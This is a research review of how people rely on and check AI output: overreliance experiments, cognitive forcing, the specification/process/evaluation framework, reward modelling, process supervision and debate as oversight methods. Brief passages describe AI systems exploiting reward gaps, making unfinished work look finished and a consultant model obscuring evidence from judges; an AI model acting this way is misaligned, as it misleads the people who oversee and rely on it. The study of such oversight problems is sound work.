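Help with checking can lead people to accept mistakes they would have avoided on their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked people to look at pictures of meals and pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. People who saw a wrong suggestion from an AI, along with an explanation, were right only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who judged the same pictures alone.

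### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, as when a traveller books a flight because an agent misread the price. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right, as when a programmer throws away correct code because an AI wrote it.

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) cites research in which people gave an algorithm's numerical predictions more weight than a person's. In other research, people stopped following an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it did better than the human alternative. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that both tendencies vary from person to person, for reasons the study could not identify.

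Experimenters usually show people a series of AI answers, some of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they accept. Someone who accepts eight of ten wrong answers has an overreliance rate of 80%. This rate has to be compared with how people do without help, because they might have given the same wrong answers anyway. On a yes-or-no question, someone guessing at random will agree with a wrong answer half the time. Experimenters also have to count how many right answers people accept, because someone who rejects every answer has an overreliance rate of zero.

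*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,026 people answered questions about videos. Some had no AI, and some had a helpful assistant running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A third group's assistant was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible wrong answers in the third. The group without AI provides a baseline for estimating both what people gain from good answers and what they lose from bad ones.

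### When a check pays

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, though not necessarily consciously.

A simple rule captures the idea. Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong, L the loss from accepting a wrong output, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, and *c* the cost of the check in time and effort. Checking pays when

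*d* × *p* × L > *c*

Suppose an output has a 5% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost $200, and a check catches 80% of mistakes. Checking then saves 0.8 × 0.05 × $200 = $8 on average, so a sensible person does a check that costs $5 and skips one that costs $15. Someone who skips the $15 check will accept every wrong output, but they lose $10 on average instead of $17 ($15 for the check and $2 for the mistakes it misses).

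People can also choose how thoroughly to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this choice mathematically. A light check catches obvious errors, while a deeper one requires more work, such as redoing a calculation or consulting an expert. In the example, a glance that takes 1 unit of effort and catches 30% of mistakes saves 3 units, so it is worthwhile even when the full check is not.

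The rule predicts when an explanation will help. An explanation can get people to check when they otherwise wouldn't, either by making checking quicker, which lowers *c*, or by making a mistake easier to see, which raises *d*. But an explanation that only lowers *c* from 15 to 12 should change nothing, because 12 is still more than 8.

An explanation can also do harm by changing the person's estimate of *p*. If a fluent explanation convinces someone that the chance of a mistake is 2%, a check seems to save only 3.2, and they skip even the one that costs 5, although it would really save 8. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly argues that explanations improve decisions when they help people verify the answer, and otherwise tend to make people trust the AI whether or not it is right.

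### Testing the rule with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five online studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were on their own. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

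The first study varied the size of the maze. When given only a suggestion, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the route made no clear difference on either, but it reduced overreliance on hard mazes (50 by 50), where tracing a path unaided takes the most effort. The team had expected a reduction on medium mazes too, and suggests that they weren't hard enough. That explanation is somewhat unconvincing, because nobody could say in advance how hard a maze had to be for highlighting to help.

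The other studies tested the account more directly. When the AI gave its route as written directions ("left, up, right"), people overrelied as much as they did with no explanation, presumably because following the directions was as tedious as solving the maze. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. In the fourth study, people overrelied less on mazes that paid 50 cents for a correct answer than on mazes that paid one cent. In the fifth, people were willing to give up more of their reward for an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

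These results are good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes and how useful it is. But the mazes were an unusually favourable setting, because every wrong suggestion came with an explanation that revealed the mistake, such as a path through a wall. A chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer may not reveal the mistake so clearly.

### Explanations that argue for a wrong answer

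Si, Goyal and colleagues studied that less favourable case in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). Eighty people each judged whether 20 factual claims, such as one about the number of Neptune's moons, were true. Half the claims were true, and their writers had tried to make them hard to judge.

The researchers divided participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, a GPT-3.5 explanation of why the claim was true or false, two GPT-3.5 explanations, one for each side, or both the passages and the single explanation. The single explanation reached the right verdict on 78% of claims. The table shows how often people judged claims correctly when that verdict was right and when it was wrong.

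| What people saw | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all the claims, people with an explanation were right 74% of the time and people with passages 73%. The explanation took a minute to use and the passages two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had no help. Many said that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. The most common reason for rejecting a wrong explanation was that it contradicted itself.

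Explanations that argued both sides reduced overreliance but made people less accurate when the AI was right. Accuracy was 21 percentage points higher than with a single explanation on the claims that the single explanation got wrong, and 14 points lower on the others. If those figures held for other error rates, two-sided explanations would produce more correct judgements only when the AI was wrong more than 40% of the time (14 ÷ (14 + 21)). By the same calculation, passages would beat the single explanation only when it was wrong more than about 30% of the time. When a model is usually right, the one-sided explanation gives people better results on average but makes them more likely to accept the model's mistakes.

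### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of explanations from that of links to sources. They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, drawn from questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. A fictional model called Theta answered every question and was wrong half the time. The researchers prepared its answers with real AI tools in 2024. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

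| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, even without an explanation, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that mislead people. A comparison matters because some of those who agreed with Theta would have made the same mistake alone.

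Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on sources reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

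Participants also had little reason to spend time checking. People who clicked spent about twice as long on the question, and everyone received the same payment regardless of their score, so L in the rule was close to zero. Someone checking facts for a report would have more reason to click.

The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Earlier research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found that citations can raise trust even when they support a claim weakly. Good evidence may not be enough to improve people's judgement. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links each claim in an answer about scientific papers to its evidence. People trusted the answers less when they used it, but relied on them just as much. One likely reason is that the interface was hard to use, so checking still took effort.

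Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time and with the consistent wrong ones 83.3% of the time. The contradictions were accidental, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. The contradictions resemble the route through the wall, but most people still agreed with the answer.

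### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a deliberate pause can stop a doctor from settling on the first diagnosis that fits. Buçinca and colleagues tried three versions with pictures of meals. In one, the AI's suggestion appeared only if the person asked for it. In another, people made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the AI's. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

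The study recruited 199 participants online, and each tried two of its designs. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. The table combines the three forcing designs and compares them with designs that showed the suggestion and explanation at once.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
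| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance, but they still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI. Their score on those questions, which made up a quarter of the total, rose by 19 points. That alone should have raised their overall score by nearly five points. It rose by one, which implies that they lost roughly five points on the questions the AI got right.

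When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. A company that chooses its interface by asking customers what they prefer could therefore pick one that leads to worse judgement in those cases. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can raise mental load and make people perform worse.

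Forcing helped some people more than others. Participants had to find the ingredient and choose the best replacement for it. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work got both parts right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For everyone else the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Calculation or habit?

Buçinca and colleagues attribute overreliance to habit. They argue that people mostly think quickly and automatically, and form a general impression of an AI's competence instead of judging each suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that forcing works because it makes relying on the AI take more time or effort. That doesn't quite fit the 30-second wait, because people have already waited by the time the suggestion appears. A better explanation may be that the wait gives people time to find their own answer, which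 they can then compare with the AI's with little effort.

The two accounts are compatible, since a general impression is also a quick way to estimate *p*. But the impression can come from the wrong things. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people rated on a seven-point scale how well Theta justified its answers. Answers with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when right and 5.51 when wrong. People were failing to see which answers needed a check, more than they were deciding that a check would take too much effort.

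The same thing happens when people review the work of agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), six participants said they accepted a wrong outcome because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and four cited the existence of evidence. Showing more of the process may not make checking easier. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described long reasoning traces as repetitive and hard to follow, and some went to outside sources to check a step.

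Financial incentives reduce the effect, as the maze study found, but don't remove it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people were less willing to admit they didn't know even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

The effect of time pressure is harder to interpret. In a pathology task in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), average reliance on the AI's advice, measured from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. The difference is small and may be due to chance. Either account could explain a real increase, because a shortage of time gives people more reason to skip checking and also pushes them towards mental shortcuts.

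People can also pick up checking habits from each other. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a group whose members see how others use AI. When unchecked use was visible, checking collapsed, and when checking was highly visible, nearly everyone did it. This result is only a hypothesis about real people.

On this evidence, effort and reward explain a good deal about whether people check, and fluency and habit help explain why they check the wrong things. An interface therefore has to make checking easy and show people where a mistake is likely.

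### Do people and AI do better together?

Help with checking should keep people from spoiling good answers as well as from accepting mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, most of which used non-generative AI. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

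People and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. When the AI is more accurate, a person who can't tell which of its answers are wrong will tend to lower the accuracy by overruling it. In Si and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-3.5 reached the right verdict on 78% of claims, while people who saw its explanations scored 74%, so they would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it.

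In October 2026 the same team published an update limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). This estimate's uncertainty range overlaps with the earlier one's, so it doesn't show that the problem has grown.

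The update found that AI helped people more when it gave an explanation. This may not contradict the experiments in which explanations misled people. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that if an AI is more accurate than the person, anything that makes the person agree with it more often, including blind trust, will raise their score. Results were also better when people and AI did different parts of a task, which reduces the need to judge the AI's every answer. Neither finding shows what caused the improvement. The results varied enormously between experiments, and the team checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

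### Stronger models and rarer mistakes

Most of these experiments used AI that was much less accurate than current models. The simulated systems were right 75% or 80% of the time, Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and Theta was right only half the time. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also showed participants answers, half of which were wrong. Researchers do this because they need enough mistakes to study. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, found that about a third of the studies it covered used simulated AI, and criticised the field's dependence on online workers.

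As models improve, checking can stop being worthwhile. If the chance of a mistake in the earlier example falls from 5% to 1%, a check saves 1.6 instead of 8, which is less than the 5 it costs. People who stop checking will accept every remaining mistake, so their overreliance rate rises to 100%. Yet their average loss, including the cost of checking, falls from 7 to 2. A high overreliance rate therefore doesn't always mean that people are worse off.

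The calculation is different when mistakes are expensive. If an agent's error could cost 5,000 and it makes errors on 1% of tasks, a check that catches 80% of them still saves an average of 40 per task. It saves less if the errors the agent still makes are harder to notice, which is likely if training has made its wrong answers more persuasive. People checking such an agent may also develop approval fatigue. An online quiz in which a quarter or half of the answers are wrong can't measure that.

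## Are the three problems separate, and are they enough?

Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (*AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI*, 2023) derived the three parts of interactive alignment from the three steps of the interaction cycle. The division is most useful if the parts can go wrong separately and if a designer who attends to all three won't miss anything important.

### Telling the parts apart

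The three problems can occur separately. The traveller whose agent charged the wrong card got the right flight, but by a method they would have refused. A research agent can cite its sources faithfully while answering a broader question than the user asked. The referees of the Kepler proof knew exactly what it was supposed to show and still couldn't certify it.

One mechanism can help with more than one of the problems, as the editable steps in the spreadsheet tool help with all three. The problems are still separate, because a user can read a list of steps and agree with the goal it implies while rejecting the method.

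When something goes wrong, it is harder to say which part has failed. Sherry asked for average mission lengths, and the tool counted only shuttle flights. One designer could call this a misread request and have the tool ask what she counts as a mission. Another could call it a poor method of counting and make the formula easier to change. Dividing alignment into three problems doesn't determine which designer is right, and either change would help Sherry.

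The gulfs overlap too, since the Process Gulf lies across both of Norman's.

The 2023 version of the proposal also divided each of the three parts in two, and the 2024 version dropped such divisions. The simpler scheme is easier to apply, but a designer who asks only whether an interface supports evaluation could accept something like the computer check of the Kepler proof, which verified the result without explaining it.

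### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people often need to look at output before they can say what they want from it, whereas the interaction cycle suggests that they decide what they want first and then check whether they have it.

EvalGen is a tool for developers who run the same prompt on many pieces of text and need automatic checks on the results. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and then writes several possible checks for each one. A check is either a short program or a prompt that asks a model to grade the output. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

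Nine people who used language models in their work tried EvalGen on a prompt for extracting names from 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants required the extracted names to be proper nouns and at first rejected any output that contained something else, but after seeing more outputs they decided that most of the names being proper nouns was enough. Another participant noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag in "#Nike" while others gave just "Nike", and had to reconsider the rule about hashtags, saying "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

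Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out the criteria.

The two examples may be different kinds of change. With the hashtags, the outputs led the participant to a question they hadn't considered, and answering it made the specification more complete. With the proper nouns, the participants relaxed a standard after seeing the model miss it. They may have realised that the standard was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes, in which case the output was shaping the standard they were supposed to judge it by. The study can't distinguish these explanations, but researchers could show the same people output from a better model and see whether they went back to the stricter rule.

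People's grades did not always reflect their preferences either. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

The study was small and gave people a task, though they could change the prompt. Someone who had run a similar prompt for months might start with firmer criteria. But goals often change in longer projects too. In a survey for *Urbanite* (Moreira, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), four of ten researchers who had built tools for analysing city data said their project's goals had been unclear or had changed.

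Much of the research on AI assistance can't detect this kind of change because it fixes the goal in advance. TiCoder's participants, for example, judged programs against a goal that someone else had written. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) similarly criticizes benchmarks for longer conversations, which often start from a well-defined task and an incomplete first instruction, and so leave out users whose intentions are still abstract.

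### How far the repeating cycle helps

Terry and colleagues have a reply to the objection about order, which is that the cycle repeats and the user can confirm the system's interpretation before, during or after the work. Someone who learns from a draft what they wanted can begin the next cycle with a better request.

The steps can even come before the goal. Urbanite, which Moreira and colleagues designed around the three problems, lets a user and a language model build an analysis as a diagram, in which each box has a plain-language description and some code. In one scenario, the user recreates a published system for exploring social media activity in cities without stating a goal. They write code to load the data, the model describes each step, and Urbanite combines these descriptions into a statement of the overall task, which the user can edit. But a goal inferred from the steps will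 tend to match them even if they are wrong, so checking the result against it is a weak test.

The reply works as a defence of the concepts, but an interface that treats them as separate stages will frustrate people. EvalGen's participants couldn't add a criterion while grading. They had to wait for the checks to finish, go past the results and start again. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs before choosing any criteria. Shankar and colleagues concluded that such tools should let people revise the criteria and the checks together.

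Moreira and colleagues also found that three headings were not enough when they turned the triad into design goals. They wrote one goal for specification, one for process and two for evaluation, then added two that apply to all three. These were to let users move back and forth between the parts and work at different levels of detail within each.

A repeating cycle also leaves open what to do with earlier grades. If a developer relaxes a rule at the thirtieth output, some of the first 29 grades may now be wrong. Several participants in the EvalGen study went back to change their earlier grades. A tool could show which ones the new rule affects.

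Another way to avoid fixed stages is to divide the interaction by role. Dasgupta and colleagues pair four human roles with four AI roles: explorer with guide, investigator with informant, teacher with student, and judge with advocate. People can switch roles repeatedly in one session. An analyst studying a rise in factory defects might explore the data with few expectations, investigate one machine, and then judge whether to stop production. The analyst evaluates output in every role but needs different support in each, such as seeing unfamiliar patterns while exploring and the consequences of a mistake while judging. The triad doesn't show that difference. However, the role scheme is still conceptual, and no study has tested whether it helps designers.

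### What carries over between tasks

The triad mostly describes work on one task. *SPEAR* adds two parts for what happens over many tasks.

Adaptation alignment concerns what an agent should carry forward from earlier work. In the flight example, the traveller says that Kennedy airport is fine if it saves at least $100. Suppose the agent saves this as a preference and applies it to later trips. On a later trip, the traveller might care more about a short journey to the airport but accept Kennedy because the agent proposes it. Each such acceptance would look like further evidence that the preference is right.

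A designer who used the triad to check any one of these bookings might find nothing wrong. The agent explained its choice, the traveller approved it, and the price and times were correct. But a trade-off for one trip became a general rule without anyone deciding that it should. *SPEAR* recommends letting users see and edit what an agent has saved, and having the agent ask whether to keep the $100 rule for future trips.

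Recalibration alignment concerns how people adjust their trust, expectations and behaviour as they learn what an agent can do. Suppose the agent applied the $100 rule to only one booking, but the traveller believes it will remember the rule. They don't mention it on the next trip, and the agent books Kennedy to save $20. The request was incomplete because the traveller had a false belief about the agent's memory. A message saying that the preference applied only to that booking would have prevented the mistake. After several good bookings, the traveller may also start reading only the summary of each itinerary. *SPEAR* treats such changes as improvements only if the traveller's expectations fit what the agent does.

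Recalibration overlaps with the three problems more than adaptation does. Specification alignment already includes understanding what a system can do, and evaluation alignment covers checking the itinerary. Recalibration adds that a user's understanding can get worse with experience, even when every booking so far has gone well. Adaptation concerns which decisions should still apply after the task ends, which none of the three problems covers.

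Terry and colleagues did discuss systems that learn from use, but as a direction for research. For example, the spreadsheet tool could try different ways of wording its steps and keep those that users understood best. A model could learn from its failures at arithmetic and warn later users about them. They also noted that a constantly changing interface can frustrate people and force them to relearn it.

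*SPEAR* reports no study of its own, so its examples show how things could go wrong but not how often they do. The field studies of Cocoa and of web agents for blind users each lasted a week, which is probably too short for a convenient workaround to become a habit.

### People who have to agree with each other

Terry and colleagues leave teams to future research. Members of a team have to agree with each other as well as with the AI. The participants in the EvalGen study worked alone, but two of them show what can go wrong in a team.

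All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One took this to mean that the model should ignore any name written as a hashtag, so "#Nike" should produce nothing. Another wanted the model to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, a program that looked for the hashtag symbol, and it suited only the second participant.

If these two had been colleagues, they could have approved the same criterion and the same check without discovering that they disagreed. Confirming the wording with each of them separately wouldn't have helped, because both would have said yes. Asking each of them what the output should be for a tweet containing "#Nike" would have revealed the difference. A team of four has six pairs of people who could disagree in this way, in addition to the four people who could each disagree with the AI.

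Misunderstandings of this kind are common in mixed teams. In the survey by Moreira and colleagues, five of the ten researchers reported communication breakdowns between urban specialists and visualization experts, and the most common barrier was unclear or incompatible terminology. An AI could add to the confusion. One expert who tried Urbanite pointed out that a language model might not account for differences in technical terms between countries.

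A team also has to decide who may approve what, which none of the three problems covers. If an agent asks to pay for a service and two members disagree, an interface that gives "the user" control doesn't settle whose approval counts.

### What supports the framework

Terry and colleagues tested their vocabulary on four existing systems: Midjourney, PromptPaint, GitHub Copilot and the spreadsheet tool. They sorted each system's features under the three headings themselves and looked for gaps. Midjourney, for example, seemed to them to offer no control over means, so they suggested letting users limit it to part of its training data, such as work by female artists. They did not test whether artists would want this control.

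They also argue that people have a better experience with such features than without them. For the spreadsheet tool, they cite participants who found the steps useful for understanding code and fixing mistakes. But the steps didn't save time or requests compared with prompting advice. Even a clear advantage would have been evidence for the steps, not the framework, because Liu and colleagues built the tool before the framework existed.

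Urbanite is better evidence in this respect because its designers started from the three problems. They developed three scenarios with urban experts who were also co-authors, and interviewed six other experts, who were mostly positive. Five computer scientists rated Urbanite's output when it was given the goals of ten published systems. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average ratings were 1.65 for matching the intended goal, 1.6 for covering the necessary steps and 1.5 for the quality of the resulting diagram.

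These scores suggest that Urbanite usually gives people a reasonable starting point, but they don't measure what users achieved with the model's output. Moreira and colleagues also drew on their survey and an earlier tool of their own in designing Urbanite, and they didn't compare it with a tool designed without the triad, so it is impossible to tell how much the triad contributed.

It is also unclear how consistently different people would apply the terms. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) audited benchmarks on eight dimensions, three of them taken from the triad. Their two coders agreed only moderately on the specification dimension.

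### Testing it on designers

The easiest useful experiment would test whether the triad helps designers find problems. Researchers could ask designers to list the faults of an existing interface, giving half of them the triad and the other half the 18 guidelines by Amershi and colleagues. They would then watch people use the interface and count how many of each group's predicted problems occurred and how many real problems each group missed.

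Finding faults is easier than building something good, so a stronger experiment would have design teams build systems. Researchers could randomly assign teams to study the triad, the 18 guidelines or neither, and give them all the same model, time and brief, such as an agent for booking business travel. Travellers who didn't know what each team had studied would then use the prototypes for several weeks on a simulated booking site. Some tasks would include an ambiguous request, an expired payment account or a flight that arrived too late.

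The main measure would be whether travellers got the trip they would have chosen with full information. The researchers would also record unnoticed mistakes and the time people spent. Someone with no stake in the three-problem division should choose these measures, because a test organised around those problems would favour the teams that had studied them.

Such an experiment would be expensive because it compares teams rather than travellers. If hundreds of people tried two prototypes, the study would still compare only two designs. Even with 20 teams in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups only if that difference were large, at least about 0.9 times the typical spread in scores between teams.

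Another group of teams could work with *SPEAR*'s five parts. If adaptation and recalibration matter, this group's prototypes should do better in the later weeks, when the preferences an agent saved at the start are out of date.

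## How does interactive alignment relate to training and testing models?

An AI company that wants its travel-booking agent to book better trips can redesign the interface or train a better model. Terry and colleagues name these as the two main strategies for narrowing the gulfs between users and AI systems. They focus on the interface, but also expect methods developed for training models to help the models' users.

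### Two programmes

Model-centric alignment is work that changes or tests the model itself, through training, feedback or benchmarks.

| | Model-centric alignment | Interactive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model | One system's work on one task |
| Whose goals | Those of the developers and the people who rate answers for them | Those of the person using the system |
| Timing | Mostly before release | During use |
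| Evidence | Benchmark scores and raters' preferences | Whether users get, and can recognise, what they wanted |

Training helps everyone who uses a model without taking any of their attention, but most of it happens before they type a request. It can teach a model to build a TODO app from a four-word request, or to ask a good question first, but only the user knows whether the app has to run on a phone.

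Training can also protect people other than the user. A fraudster might achieve all three kinds of interactive alignment by stating a goal clearly, approving every step and checking the result, but developers can train the model to refuse to help with the fraud.

Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford match the three kinds of interactive alignment with problems that safety researchers already study. They pair specification with outer alignment, the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what developers want. They pair process with the supervision of reasoning steps, and evaluation with scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge unaided. The two items in each pair are related but not equivalent. A rater's judgement changes the model for everyone, while a user's judgement usually affects only what happens next in one task.

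### Rewards and requests

Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions, often goes together with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers use raters' comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If one draft of the toast for Taylor scores 2 and another scores 1, the model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the first. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices, then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

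Designing a reward is like writing a request, because in both cases someone states a goal for a system and may leave something out. A user who forgets to mention the phone gets one unsuitable app, but a faulty reward affects every later conversation. Training also tends to produce behavior that exploits gaps in the reward, as with the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp the ball.

Training models to follow instructions lets users of an interface write plainer requests, but it doesn't remove the specification problem. Terry and colleagues cite studies in which people still struggled to get what they wanted from models trained this way.

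A system that asks about the user's intentions can still game its specification. Its questions can fill in what the user's request left out, but they don't change the reward that shaped the model's habits. A model that has learned to make unfinished work look finished may do so however clear the request is. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that asking prevents specification gaming because the system no longer pursues an assumed goal.

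### Supervising the steps

Developers can reward a model for its final answer or for each reasoning step. When they reward steps, which is called process supervision, they mark down a faulty step even if the final answer is right, as when two arithmetic mistakes cancel out. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues showed that process supervision can improve the answers of models that reason step by step, though it required expensive human judgements of individual steps.

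Terry and colleagues expect users to benefit too, because an interface can show them more reliable reasoning and let them follow how the model derived its answer. This works only if users can follow the steps and the steps reflect what determined the answer, which they often don't. Scoring steps for correctness makes it more likely that users can follow them, but doesn't guarantee that they reflect what determined the answer. It also gives users no control, because raters score the steps before release. Vishwarupe and colleagues count written reasoning as user control or help with checking only if a test measures what the user can do with it.

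Interpretability research studies the computation inside a model. One branch tries to work out the algorithms a network has learned. Another, which Angie Boggust and colleagues call abstraction alignment, compares the concepts a model uses with those that people use. Interface designers can use such findings to display a model's internal state or let the user change it. The dashboard of a chatbot's assumptions about its user is one example. Designers can also give users control without fully explaining the model, for example by letting them restrict which words it may produce next.

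### Debate and smaller judgements

Many methods of scalable oversight assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. If one system claims that a TODO app keeps its data private, the other can point to the line of code that sends tasks to an outside company, and the judge then has to check only that line.

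Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses AI assistants to help people evaluate an AI system's work. Developers first train assistants on evaluation tasks that people can judge, such as checking whether a summary matches a chapter. The assistants then help people judge something larger, such as a novel, and developers use those judgements to train a more capable system. That system could help with even harder evaluations.

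Terry and colleagues write that both methods "will" produce AI whose outputs are easier for people to evaluate during ordinary use. Debate research doesn't test this directly, because a person using a chatbot hears from only one model. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that this situation resembles consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Researchers use consultancy as a baseline for debate, and judges have done worse with it than with debate when experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. When the judges were human, many of their mistakes in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

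*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested various ways of helping human judges against a more realistic baseline, in which people consult a capable model that isn't wrong half the time. Neither of its two studies found an overall advantage for the groups that received help. According to the paper, no published test was known in which an oversight method had beaten open consultation with a modern frontier model.

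Other results are more encouraging:

- *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser reduced it by 1.3%.
- In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. On related subtopics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that change was not statistically significant.

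The second result compares people with their own earlier answers, so it can't show that a debate helped them more than a conversation with a good chatbot would have. After the debate, they were still wrong about 40% of the time. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be due to chance.

Debate may still be useful in its original role as a training method. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to label answers for training. The paper also cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap between overseer and system. Success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

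The evidence for dividing a judgement into parts is weaker. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Today's models could help such judges more, as CriticGPT helped people reviewing code. A product could also offer a debate directly, with a button that prompts a second model to argue the opposing case. The experiment with two-sided explanations suggests that this would stop people from accepting some wrong answers but also lead them to reject some right ones.

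### Checks with a known chance of success

Zhang and colleagues try to make conversation with a single model more dependable. They borrow the interactive proof from computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be dishonest. The user accepts a claim only after enough checks, and a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds.

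For example, suppose a model wrongly labels a conference schedule as free of conflicts. The schedule breaks one of its 50 requirements. An organiser who checks one requirement at random has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the conflict. Ten such checks, each chosen at random from all 50, would find it only 18% of the time, and it would take 149 to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Checking all 50 requirements once would be quicker.

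Random checks work much better when a single mistake would show up in many of the possible tests. For example, a standard random test can check the product of two large tables of numbers without redoing the multiplication, and each run catches a wrong product at least half the time. Five independent runs would all miss the error at most one time in 32.

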